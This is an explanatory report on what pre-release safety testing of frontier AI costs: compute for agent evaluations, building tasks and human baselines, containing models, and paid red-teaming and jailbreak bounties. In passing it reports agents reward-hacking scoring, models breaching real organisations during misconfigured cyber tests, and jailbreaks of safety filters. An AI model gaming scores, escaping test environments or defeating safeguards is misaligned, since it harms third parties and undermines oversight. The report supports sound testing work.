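# What safety testing before release costs frontier AI developers in time and money

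## The computing cost of running automated tests

In an automated test, one program sets a model a task, the model works on it, and another program scores the outcome. Developers run such tests before a release to find out, for instance, whether a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) can break into a computer network or carry out AI research on its own. The older tests are static: one question goes in, one answer comes out. Newer ones consist of agent runs, in which the model uses tools over many steps and may work for hours on a single task. The same formula covers the bill for both:

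*cost of one evaluation = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + machines + grading*

A token is a word or part of a word. AI companies charge by the token for the text that a model reads (input) and writes (output). The formula gives the running cost, which a tester pays again for each additional model, but leaves out the fixed cost of writing the tasks and building their environments.

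Test suites range from a single task that spans a whole simulated company network to several hundred short tasks. Testers repeat attempts because a model's output is partly random, so it may fail a task once and solve it the next time. Token use rises quickly with the length of the task because agent software usually resends the record of earlier steps to the model at every new step. An agent that writes programs also needs a computer to run them on, sometimes one with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. Grading costs almost nothing when a script can check the answer, but a good deal when a second model has to read long submissions.

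Price per token varies more than any of these. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models. A million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive of them, and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the same amount of output, the prices were $75 and 40 cents. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and control logic, can matter nearly as much. On one set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of scaffold and model cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, and their scores differed by two percentage points.

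### What public evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also gives the best public account of a total cost. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and spent about $40,000 on computing. On average, each run cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens. Foundations and Princeton University funded the academic project, and OpenAI supplied free credits for testing its own models. Costs varied widely, from $13 per evaluation on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. The team never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000, half of what it spent on all the other runs.

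After the leaderboard had grown, Ndzomga (2026) reviewed its records again in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and found that 242 evaluations had cost about $46,000. Running one agent through the benchmarks in that sample cost a median of roughly $800 in fees. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the dataset held 29,923 runs by October 2026, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because of the expense.

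Two OpenAI benchmarks show what happens when each task is a long piece of work. For PaperBench, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. A judge model then checked the code and results against a detailed marking scheme. For MLE-bench, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, took 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and gave the agent 24 hours and one GPU for each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of a company that hosts AI models and datasets, turned both designs into dollars at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour. Its totals are about $9,500 for PaperBench and about $5,500 for MLE-bench. Set out by the terms of the formula, they look like this:

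| Part of the formula | PaperBench with OpenAI's o1 | MLE-bench with OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and attempts | 20 papers, one attempt each | 75 competitions, one attempt each |
| Tokens for the tested model | $8,000 | about $2,800 |
| Machines | 240 GPU-hours, $360 | 1,800 GPU-hours, $2,700 |
| Grading | $1,320 | close to nothing (a script) |
| Sum | $9,680 | about $5,500 |

The GPU-hours for MLE-bench are calculated from its time limit, while its token counts, 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, were measured. The PaperBench dollar figures are its developers' estimates of average fees.

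Both totals are for a single pass. Starace and colleagues made three passes for each model in their main comparison, which at o1's prices would come to about $29,000 per model. Grading one paper cost $66 with o3-mini as the judge and $830 with o1, although o1's accuracy score was only slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.83. At $830 per paper, grading all 20 papers comes to $16,600, twice the cost of the agent runs. An expert human grader needed tens of hours per paper.

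### Repeating the runs

The leaderboard's $40,000 covered one run of each configuration. Hugging Face says a statistically credible version would need eight runs of each, which would cost $320,000 (8 × $40,000). The repeats matter because a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. On a customer service benchmark in the same article, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

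Safety testers often need to find out what a model can do at its best, because someone who wants to misuse it can try many times and needs only one success. In the MLE-bench experiments, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with the best of eight. At $5,500 a pass, measuring the best of eight costs about $44,000.

The rarer the success a tester wants to catch, the more attempts the test needs. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds three times in ten will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but ten attempts will all fail less than 3% of the time. For a model that succeeds once in twenty, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Those 59 attempts cost roughly $60 to $120 if each agent run costs a dollar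 or two, but about $28,000 for a single paper in PaperBench, where each attempt costs about $480.

### How close these figures come to safety testing

Most of these tests measure general capability, so their prices are only a proxy for the price of a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had no cybersecurity tasks when Kapoor and colleagues published it. PaperBench and MLE-bench are closer to dangerous capability evaluations, because their developers propose both as measures of autonomy under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set out which tests each company runs and what follows from the results.

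Developers mostly disclose the number of attempts made in their own tests. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists five attempts per question in a virology test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twelve per challenge in the hacking tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lists 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 retries in tests for deception. The institute found no mention of such methods for the models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, copies with little or no training to refuse, and making such a copy takes computing that the formula leaves out. Outsiders can't calculate the cost from attempt counts alone, because the formula also includes the number of tokens and their price.

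### Why a cheap test can understate a model

Testers can limit tokens per attempt more easily than the other factors in the cost, by setting a cap at which the run stops. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has spent much of 2026 measuring what models can do beyond such caps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. (Inference compute is the computing a model uses to work on a task, not the computing used to train it.) On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, these budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual published ones. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several of the benchmarks, and newer models gained more from them than older ones.

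The number of tokens a model can use has a large effect on how it scores in tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported in July 2026 that models solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator or developer who saw only the 2-hour figure would badly underestimate the model and could not detect the error from the score alone.

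Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. As models become able to do longer tasks, a fair test needs a larger token budget.

Each further gain also takes more tokens. In an earlier study, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five take another 20 million tokens, and the five after that another 40 million. On two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, AISI saw gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling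 off.

More computing does not improve results on every test. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and AISI's medical benchmark levelled off within its usual budget. Kapoor and colleagues' finding conflicts less with AISI's other results than it appears to, because they mostly increased how long a model reasons before each step, within existing scaffolds, while AISI let the whole attempt run longer and, in many of its tests, told the model when an answer was wrong. AISI thinks extra computing helps where an agent can check its work, for example by running an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports independent results consistent with this. Success on offensive security tasks rose steadily with spending, while on defensive tasks the strongest models came close to their best within about 20 tool calls. The hacking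 tests that matter most for a release decision are therefore among the worst tests to run with fewer tokens.

### The price of one cyber range attempt

AISI's reports provide numbers for applying the formula to a real dangerous capability test. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the attack in three of them, becoming the first to do so. At that success rate, a single attempt would probably have failed to show that the model could complete the attack.

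Estimates of what such an attempt costs differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The commentator Breunig multiplied 100 million tokens by Mythos Preview's list price for output, $125 per million, to get $12,500 per attempt and $125,000 for all ten. The blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* points out that this is a ceiling, because much of the budget is input, which Anthropic lists at $25 per million. The same post cites AISI's July report on open-weight models, which put a 100-million-token range run with one of the Claude Opus 4 models at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Part of the remaining gap is due to the Opus model's lower price. Much of the rest is probably due to the steep discount that providers commonly give on text the agent sends again at each step.

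At 85 cents per million tokens, even a large suite is affordable on a modest budget. The study by McFadyen and colleagues has 71 hacking tasks. With five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, one model can use at most 17.75 billion tokens, which cost about $15,000. The true figure would be lower, because a run ends when the model succeeds. At Mythos Preview's undiscounted input price, the same maximum is about $444,000. An outsider who knows the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the cap can therefore still be wrong about the bill by a factor of thirty if they don't know the price per token.

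### Dear at the frontier, cheap soon after

In a short talk from May 2025, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. This is an order-of-magnitude guess without a breakdown, but it is believable, because four campaigns a year the size of the $320,000 example would cost $1.28 million. But Cottier also said that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a PaperBench result that costs $9,500 today would cost between about $11 and $1,060 a year later, using a newer model that does equally well.

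Falling prices do little to reduce the cost of testing a new frontier model, because the tester has to run the latest model at its fullest effort. *Praxist* (2026) reports a cost equivalent to $38,370 for one pass through the 75 MLE-bench competitions with Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum thinking budget, seven times the figure for o1-preview in 2024. The two runs differed in hardware and in how many experiments the agent could run at once, so the ratio is not a precise measure of the price trend, but the direction is clear enough. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows a wide cost gap between models within a single month. Its 555 office tasks cost $191 with Claude Opus 5 and $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna, excluding the simulated customers and the judge, and the two models scored within two percentage points of each other. A company that wants an office assistant can choose the cheaper model, but a safety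 tester has to test the one that is about to launch.

Cottier concluded that skipping the expensive tests is a false economy, because capabilities that take a large budget to elicit this year will soon be cheap for many people to elicit. That seems right for misuse risks. The high-budget score is therefore evidence of what many people may be able to do with the model in the next year or two, as well as what the few users who can afford such a run could do at launch.

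### Which savings work

Static tests can be run with much less computing because many questions in a large benchmark are redundant. Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions in computing that left the ranking of models almost unchanged. One method cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

Agent benchmarks shrink far less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 according to the same source. They start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task still requires a full run. That estimate relies on Ndzomga's method, which keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them; the information in a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that solve it, and peaks when *p* is one half. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks (a factor of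 1.8 to 3.3) and saved about $450 per agent over six benchmarks. The reduced benchmarks preserved agents' rankings well but did not predict their actual scores well, and Ndzomga calls the method inappropriate for absolute claims about capability.

Before release, a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether the model can carry out an attack, and its rank among other models does not show this. The filter also removes the tasks that nearly all earlier models failed, where a new and dangerous ability would first appear.

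Other shortcuts have a similar drawback. The cheaper version of PaperBench skips running the code and roughly halves the cost, to about $4,200, but o1's scores on it correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). *EarlyEval* (2026) explores predicting a run's outcome before the run ends. That may work well for routine comparisons, but when a model solves a hacking task only after tens of millions of tokens, stopping early brings back the error that the large budget was meant to remove. AISI is working on forecasting high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but still lists as an open question whether these forecasts can be made reliable.

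Running attempts in parallel saves time but doesn't change the token bill. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of rented machines. For a developer with a launch date, that time may be worth more than any discount. The faster turnaround also makes it practical to test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, though the developer pays the token bill again for each one.

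### What the developer itself pays

Nearly all these figures use API prices, the rates companies charge outsiders for access. These prices are the right measure for a university or an independent testing firm, unless the developer gives it free credits. Rate limits can also restrict outside testing. Starace and colleagues could not finish testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PaperBench because of Anthropic's rate limits.

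A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the API price, which may not even be set before launch. Its direct cost is the chips, power and staff time for each run, which should be less than what it charges customers if it sells at a profit. The full cost also depends on what else the chips could be doing. When a company has spare capacity, an extra evaluation costs little more than the electricity. When customers are waiting for access, testing displaces sales, and the cost approaches the API price. When the chips would otherwise be training the next model, testing delays that model, and the cost of the delay is harder to estimate in dollars but could be larger than in either other case. None of the works above gives a developer's internal figure. For a model already on sale, the API price is probably a fair upper estimate of the direct cost, but a poor guide to the cost of diverting chips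 from training.

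## Building the tests: tasks, human comparison data and secure environments

Building a safety test is mostly skilled labour. The best documented case is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how well AI agents work without human help. Its tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its figures are a fair guide to the cost of tests for autonomy and hacking, but a weaker guide for tests of biological or chemical weapons knowledge.

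### From a threat model to a working task

Test builders start with a threat model, which describes who could do serious harm with an AI model and by what steps. They look for a step that is hard for attackers today and design a task that requires it. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, preferred tests of hacking to tests of general coding and asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days. It also wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger, because a test that can only provide evidence of safety is of little use once models start scoring well on it.

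The funder, a charity, expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. That range covers whole research projects, including some that would study evaluation methods without building a test. An earlier round of its grants paid for benchmarks that the British and American government institutes then used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so the charity covered part of the fixed cost of testing two commercial products.

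Specialists then write the tasks. METR's *Bounty*, an open offer to outside contributors until a newer guide replaced it in March 2024, set a price of $200 for a detailed specification. The base price for a finished task was three times the cost of hiring a person to do it. A task that takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour would earn its writer $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus for qualities such as relevance to a specific threat. In return, the writer delivered instructions, files, a scoring program, documentation and the code to set up a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer on which the agent works.

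Someone other than the writer, with no inside knowledge of the solution, had to work through each task and log their progress every half hour. This tester looked for ambiguous instructions, missing files, accidental shortcuts and scoring bugs. METR called this checking the main difficulty in assessing submissions and expected it to take a substantial share of the labour. The writer and tester split the bounty.

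*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a weakness in that arrangement. The contributor had to recruit the tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest. But nobody completed the task under METR's own timed conditions, so METR based its estimate of the task's length mainly on the tester's report. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

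Automatic grading makes each later run cheap, but it restricts what a task can ask for. In METR's main paper on its method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that tasks with a scoring program tend to be less open-ended than real work and to need less judgment. They also say that few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly because this lowers the expected cost of having people attempt them. One mistake can ruin a real intrusion, so some of the savings made the tasks less realistic.

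### Timing skilled people

To interpret a pass or a fail, testers need to know how hard the task is. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, and calls each timed human attempt a baseline. Most of its baselines come from two task suites. HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a later study that reuses some of them. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, each with an eight-hour limit for human participants. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 97 HCAST tasks and 66 new tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less.

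METR used over 800 human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants on the two suites of longer tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other participants. METR's own staff did the 249 baselines on the very short tasks.

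The other 558 baselines account for nearly all the hours, and only 286 of them succeeded. That is about 4.5 hours per attempt and 8.8 per success (calculated here). METR bases its time estimates on successes alone because many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom or an incentive to give up and move on to a task that paid better. The estimate for a task is the geometric mean of its successful times, so successes of four and nine hours give √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, so each usable time costs more.

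METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice for this work, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, repeating the 2,529 hours of work would cost about $253,000 to $632,000, or roughly $880 to $2,200 per success on the longer tasks. The only public spending figure is lower. An author of the paper told the HCAST contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus more on the bounty and infrastructure. Spread over all the hours, $150,000 is about $59 an hour, so METR may have paid less than the advertised rate for much of the work, or the total spent on baselining may be well above $150,000.

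METR's own staff time probably cost more than the contractors did. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone who appears to be a METR researcher says that the still incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took "several researcher-years". METR's job advertisement for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* lists a salary of $250,000 to $450,000. If "several" means three, the salaries come to between $750,000 and $1.35 million (again a calculation), more than the highest estimate for the contractors.

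Paying people to attempt the tasks gives a rough measure of difficulty, because completion times depend heavily on who does the work. METR gave outside contractors several real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task rated at ten hours might therefore take someone who knows the system well an hour or two.

### Trial runs and the search for cheating

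Some faults in a task only show up when a model attempts it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes the procedure for each new model. Researchers first try the model on a small development set, where they choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch six runs of every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and the team has to restart.

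The team then searches for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check those runs and correct the scores. The team also checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model. The tester pays for this staff time, as well as the computing, for each new model.

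The runs also reveal tasks that need rebuilding. Ten months after the original paper, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) removed 15 of the suite's 170 tasks and changed the definition or human time estimate of another 53, which together make up 40% of the suite. Most of these tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit. A test's budget therefore needs to cover revisions as well as the first version.

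### Why the fixed cost recurs

Even a well-maintained test loses its value when models pass nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. METR's January update added 73 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

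METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, at 12 hours. But the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, as a METR researcher pointed out in a personal essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). A developer who wants to show before release that a model falls short of a dangerous level has to rely on that upper end, and 60 hours rules out very little.

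Adding tasks would narrow the range slowly, because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks. In the exchange with the HCAST contributor, the METR author estimated that using only 32 of the 170 tasks would make the error about 2.3 times as large, or √(170/32). Short tasks that every strong model passes do almost nothing to reduce the error, so the new tasks have to be about as long as the longest ones the model can manage. Those are the most expensive to write and time.

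The same essay estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over $1 million. The table combines that design with METR's published rates, and all its amounts are this report's own calculations.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 50 tasks at the old bounty rate (3 × 32 hours × $100) | $480,000, no bonus | $720,000, 50% bonus |
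| Two successful baselines per task | $320,000 (3,200 hours at $100, no failures) | $1.6 million (6,400 hours at $250, half of the attempts fail) |
| Sum | $800,000 | $2.3 million |

The high estimate for baselines assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Neither column includes the cost of METR's staff, computing or discarded tasks. Even so, the range is far above what most finished tests cost to run. For example, one pass of PaperBench with o1 cost less than $10,000.

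Time may be scarcer than money, because a test can be out of date before it is finished. One attempt to avoid the cost of human baselines is MirrorCode, which METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI (Rein 2026, *MirrorCode*). An agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, using its documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. The original program provides the correct outputs for grading, and the builders can make the test harder by choosing a larger program.

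Without baselines, though, developers can only guess how long a task would take a person. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may also have seen the original program during training. According to another METR reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode while its builders were still developing it.

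Two of Epoch AI's own test builders are less worried in the interview *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. They accept that a new benchmark can cost millions of dollars but expect the value of the answers to rise too. Tom Adamczewski guesses that AI tools double his speed, and thinks MirrorCode would have gone faster with three full-time engineers. Greg Burnham argues that a benchmark is informative even if models saturate it on the day it is released, because it shows that they have reached that level.

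Burnham's point holds for tracking progress, but it is less help to a developer who has to show that a model is still below a danger threshold. A saturated test can't show that, so the developer has to find other evidence. When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research ability, the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Such a survey costs very little, but outsiders have good reason to want more than the opinion of the developer's own employees.

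### The price of unpublished vulnerabilities

Cybersecurity tests can have costs besides labour. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

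This is one company's estimate for a test it had not yet built. A modest set of 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the 50-task suite in the table, and would not stay useful for testing for long. Once someone publishes a flaw, later models can learn about it in training, and may then find it from memory rather than by discovering it themselves.

One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could use the open internet to find new vulnerabilities. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be looking for weaknesses in other people's systems.

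### Keeping the model inside the test

Containing the model adds to the cost of building a test. In its bounty, METR asked for environments in which a model could do nothing dangerous or illegal, and preferred tasks that work offline, with local copies of websites and software documentation. It also asked writers to avoid artificial restrictions, because a real rogue agent would have internet access. These requirements conflict, because testers must copy, isolate or monitor each realistic feature they add.

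Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies then paused some work for weeks. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so it needs contained environments much as testing does.) OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever it did not meet the company's strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical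 cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

The lost weeks probably cost more than the repairs. If ten engineers spent four weeks on containment, their time would cost between $190,000 and $350,000 at the salaries METR advertises, not counting the delay to training or the time outside testers spend waiting. But pausing one kind of training for two weeks doesn't necessarily delay a launch by two weeks, since other work on the model can continue.

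Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter isolation, closer monitoring and earlier testing all help contain models, but that none solves the underlying problem of building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, developers will have to keep rebuilding their test environments as models improve, just as they have to keep replacing the tasks.

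## Expert red-teamers: recruitment, pay and hours

An automatically scored test can only catch problems its builders thought to look for. Developers look for others through red-teaming, in which they ask people to draw harmful behaviour out of the model or defeat its safeguards, such as refusal training and filters. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say this takes a lot of working time and money, and doubt that organisations with fewer resources could do it at scale.

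### From choosing topics to testing the repairs

Company staff pick a campaign's first topics, because they have seen the early test results and know where the new model should be stronger. For each topic they write down a working guess about who could harm whom, and how. Outside experts then add to the list or correct it.

Next, the company recruits testers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on that model's tests and safeguards, lists more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. Testers usually sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, which includes interviews with four OpenAI testers. The Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) allows people who test Anthropic's safeguards to say that they take part, but they need permission to reveal the test questions,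 the names of other testers or any weakness they found, even one that Anthropic has since fixed.

The company also decides which version of the model the testers get. A version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but it may need separate engineering work, and the results can be out of date by launch. It can also waste the experts' time. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), experts struggled to use the raw model effectively, so OpenAI concentrated on an early version trained to follow instructions. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave 10 people an early checkpoint, then 30 people a version with some safeguards. Later versions went to 65 people, and the final candidates also went to 65. Those groups add up to 170, so many testers must have taken part more than once.

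Probing can be open or targeted. In open probing, experts follow their own curiosity, which is how GPT-4o's testers discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. In targeted probing, the company specifies the threat and the format for the results. Either way, testers record the exact exchange, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. Staff then check each report against company policy, and may have to write a new one if none applies.

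Developers can fix the problems testers find with more training, a new filter or both. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a set of approved voices and added a filter that cuts off the output if the voice changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* explains that human raters scored GPT-4's answers and OpenAI trained the model towards the ones they preferred. Testers then attack the repaired version, and the cycle repeats.

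Few of these steps need specialists who are hard to find. Someone who understands biological or chemical weapons has to help define the threat, probe the model in that field and judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. Ahmad and colleagues expect this judging to require more knowledge as models improve. A security clearance is needed where checking an answer requires classified information, as with parts of nuclear weapon design. Engineers without either qualification can run the testing software, sort most reports, retrain the model and repeat old attacks.

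### What GPT-4's experts earned

The red team for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is an older but well-documented example. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. It chose them for their research or professional experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, a Financial Times article, spoke to more than a dozen of them. The experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 worked at that rate, the total fees come to:

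- low: 50 people × 10 hours × $100 = $50,000
- high: 50 people × 40 hours × $100 = $200,000

Both totals are calculated from the interviews, not reported by OpenAI. Sherwood News found that some of OpenAI's testers decline payment, so the real sum may be lower. Rates may also have risen since. METR advertises up to $250 an hour with bonuses for software engineers, though their work is different. At that rate, the same team would cost $125,000 to $500,000. A team of 100, about the size of GPT-4o's, would cost twice as much if each person worked the same hours.

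OpenAI used findings from this paid testing to retrain GPT-4 before launch. For example, Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got the early model to propose a new nerve agent. Security specialists on the team told Murgia that the model's answers in their field became considerably safer during testing. But the released model still had known failures, and Aviv Ovadya, a tester, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough".

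### Contractors, firms and prizes

Hourly contracts let a developer choose the expert and the topic. The developer pays even if the expert finds nothing, but if a known specialist spends 40 hours on a specific threat and fails, that is some evidence of safety. The developer also has to find, vet and manage each contractor itself.

A specialist firm takes over much of that work. It already has staff, tools and contracts, so it can probably start sooner. OpenAI paid one such firm, Haize Labs, for work on GPT-4o, according to Sherwood News, which didn't give the sum. Anthropic was also a customer. Leonard Tang, who runs Haize Labs, said he co-founded it partly because nobody could take the developers' safety claims at face value. He also said testers should have no conflict of interest. But a firm that depends on developers for repeat business has one, even if its work is good.

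Prizes shift the financial risk to the attackers, most of whom will earn nothing. Several of these programmes offer prizes for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a given field. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two attempts to break filters on the inputs and outputs of its models. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on a prototype. The top reward was $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version online for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a method that Anthropic accepted as universal, and the four shared $55,000.

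That is about $15 for each hour of attack. At the GPT-4 rate of $100 an hour, the same 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000. But the hours are not of equal quality, because anyone could join the public demonstration, while OpenAI chose its experts for GPT-4.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their prizes. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its early programme, up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and up to $35,000 by March 2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 for attacks on its ChatGPT agent and the same amount in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026 it doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the scheme permanent (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

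An expert who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $4,000 by spending 40 hours on a bounty. To make that back on average, the expert needs at least a 16% chance of winning a $25,000 prize, or an 8% chance of winning $50,000. Some people also take part for reputation or out of curiosity. If nobody claims a prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the best attackers may have decided that the odds were too poor to try.

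### Competitions across many models

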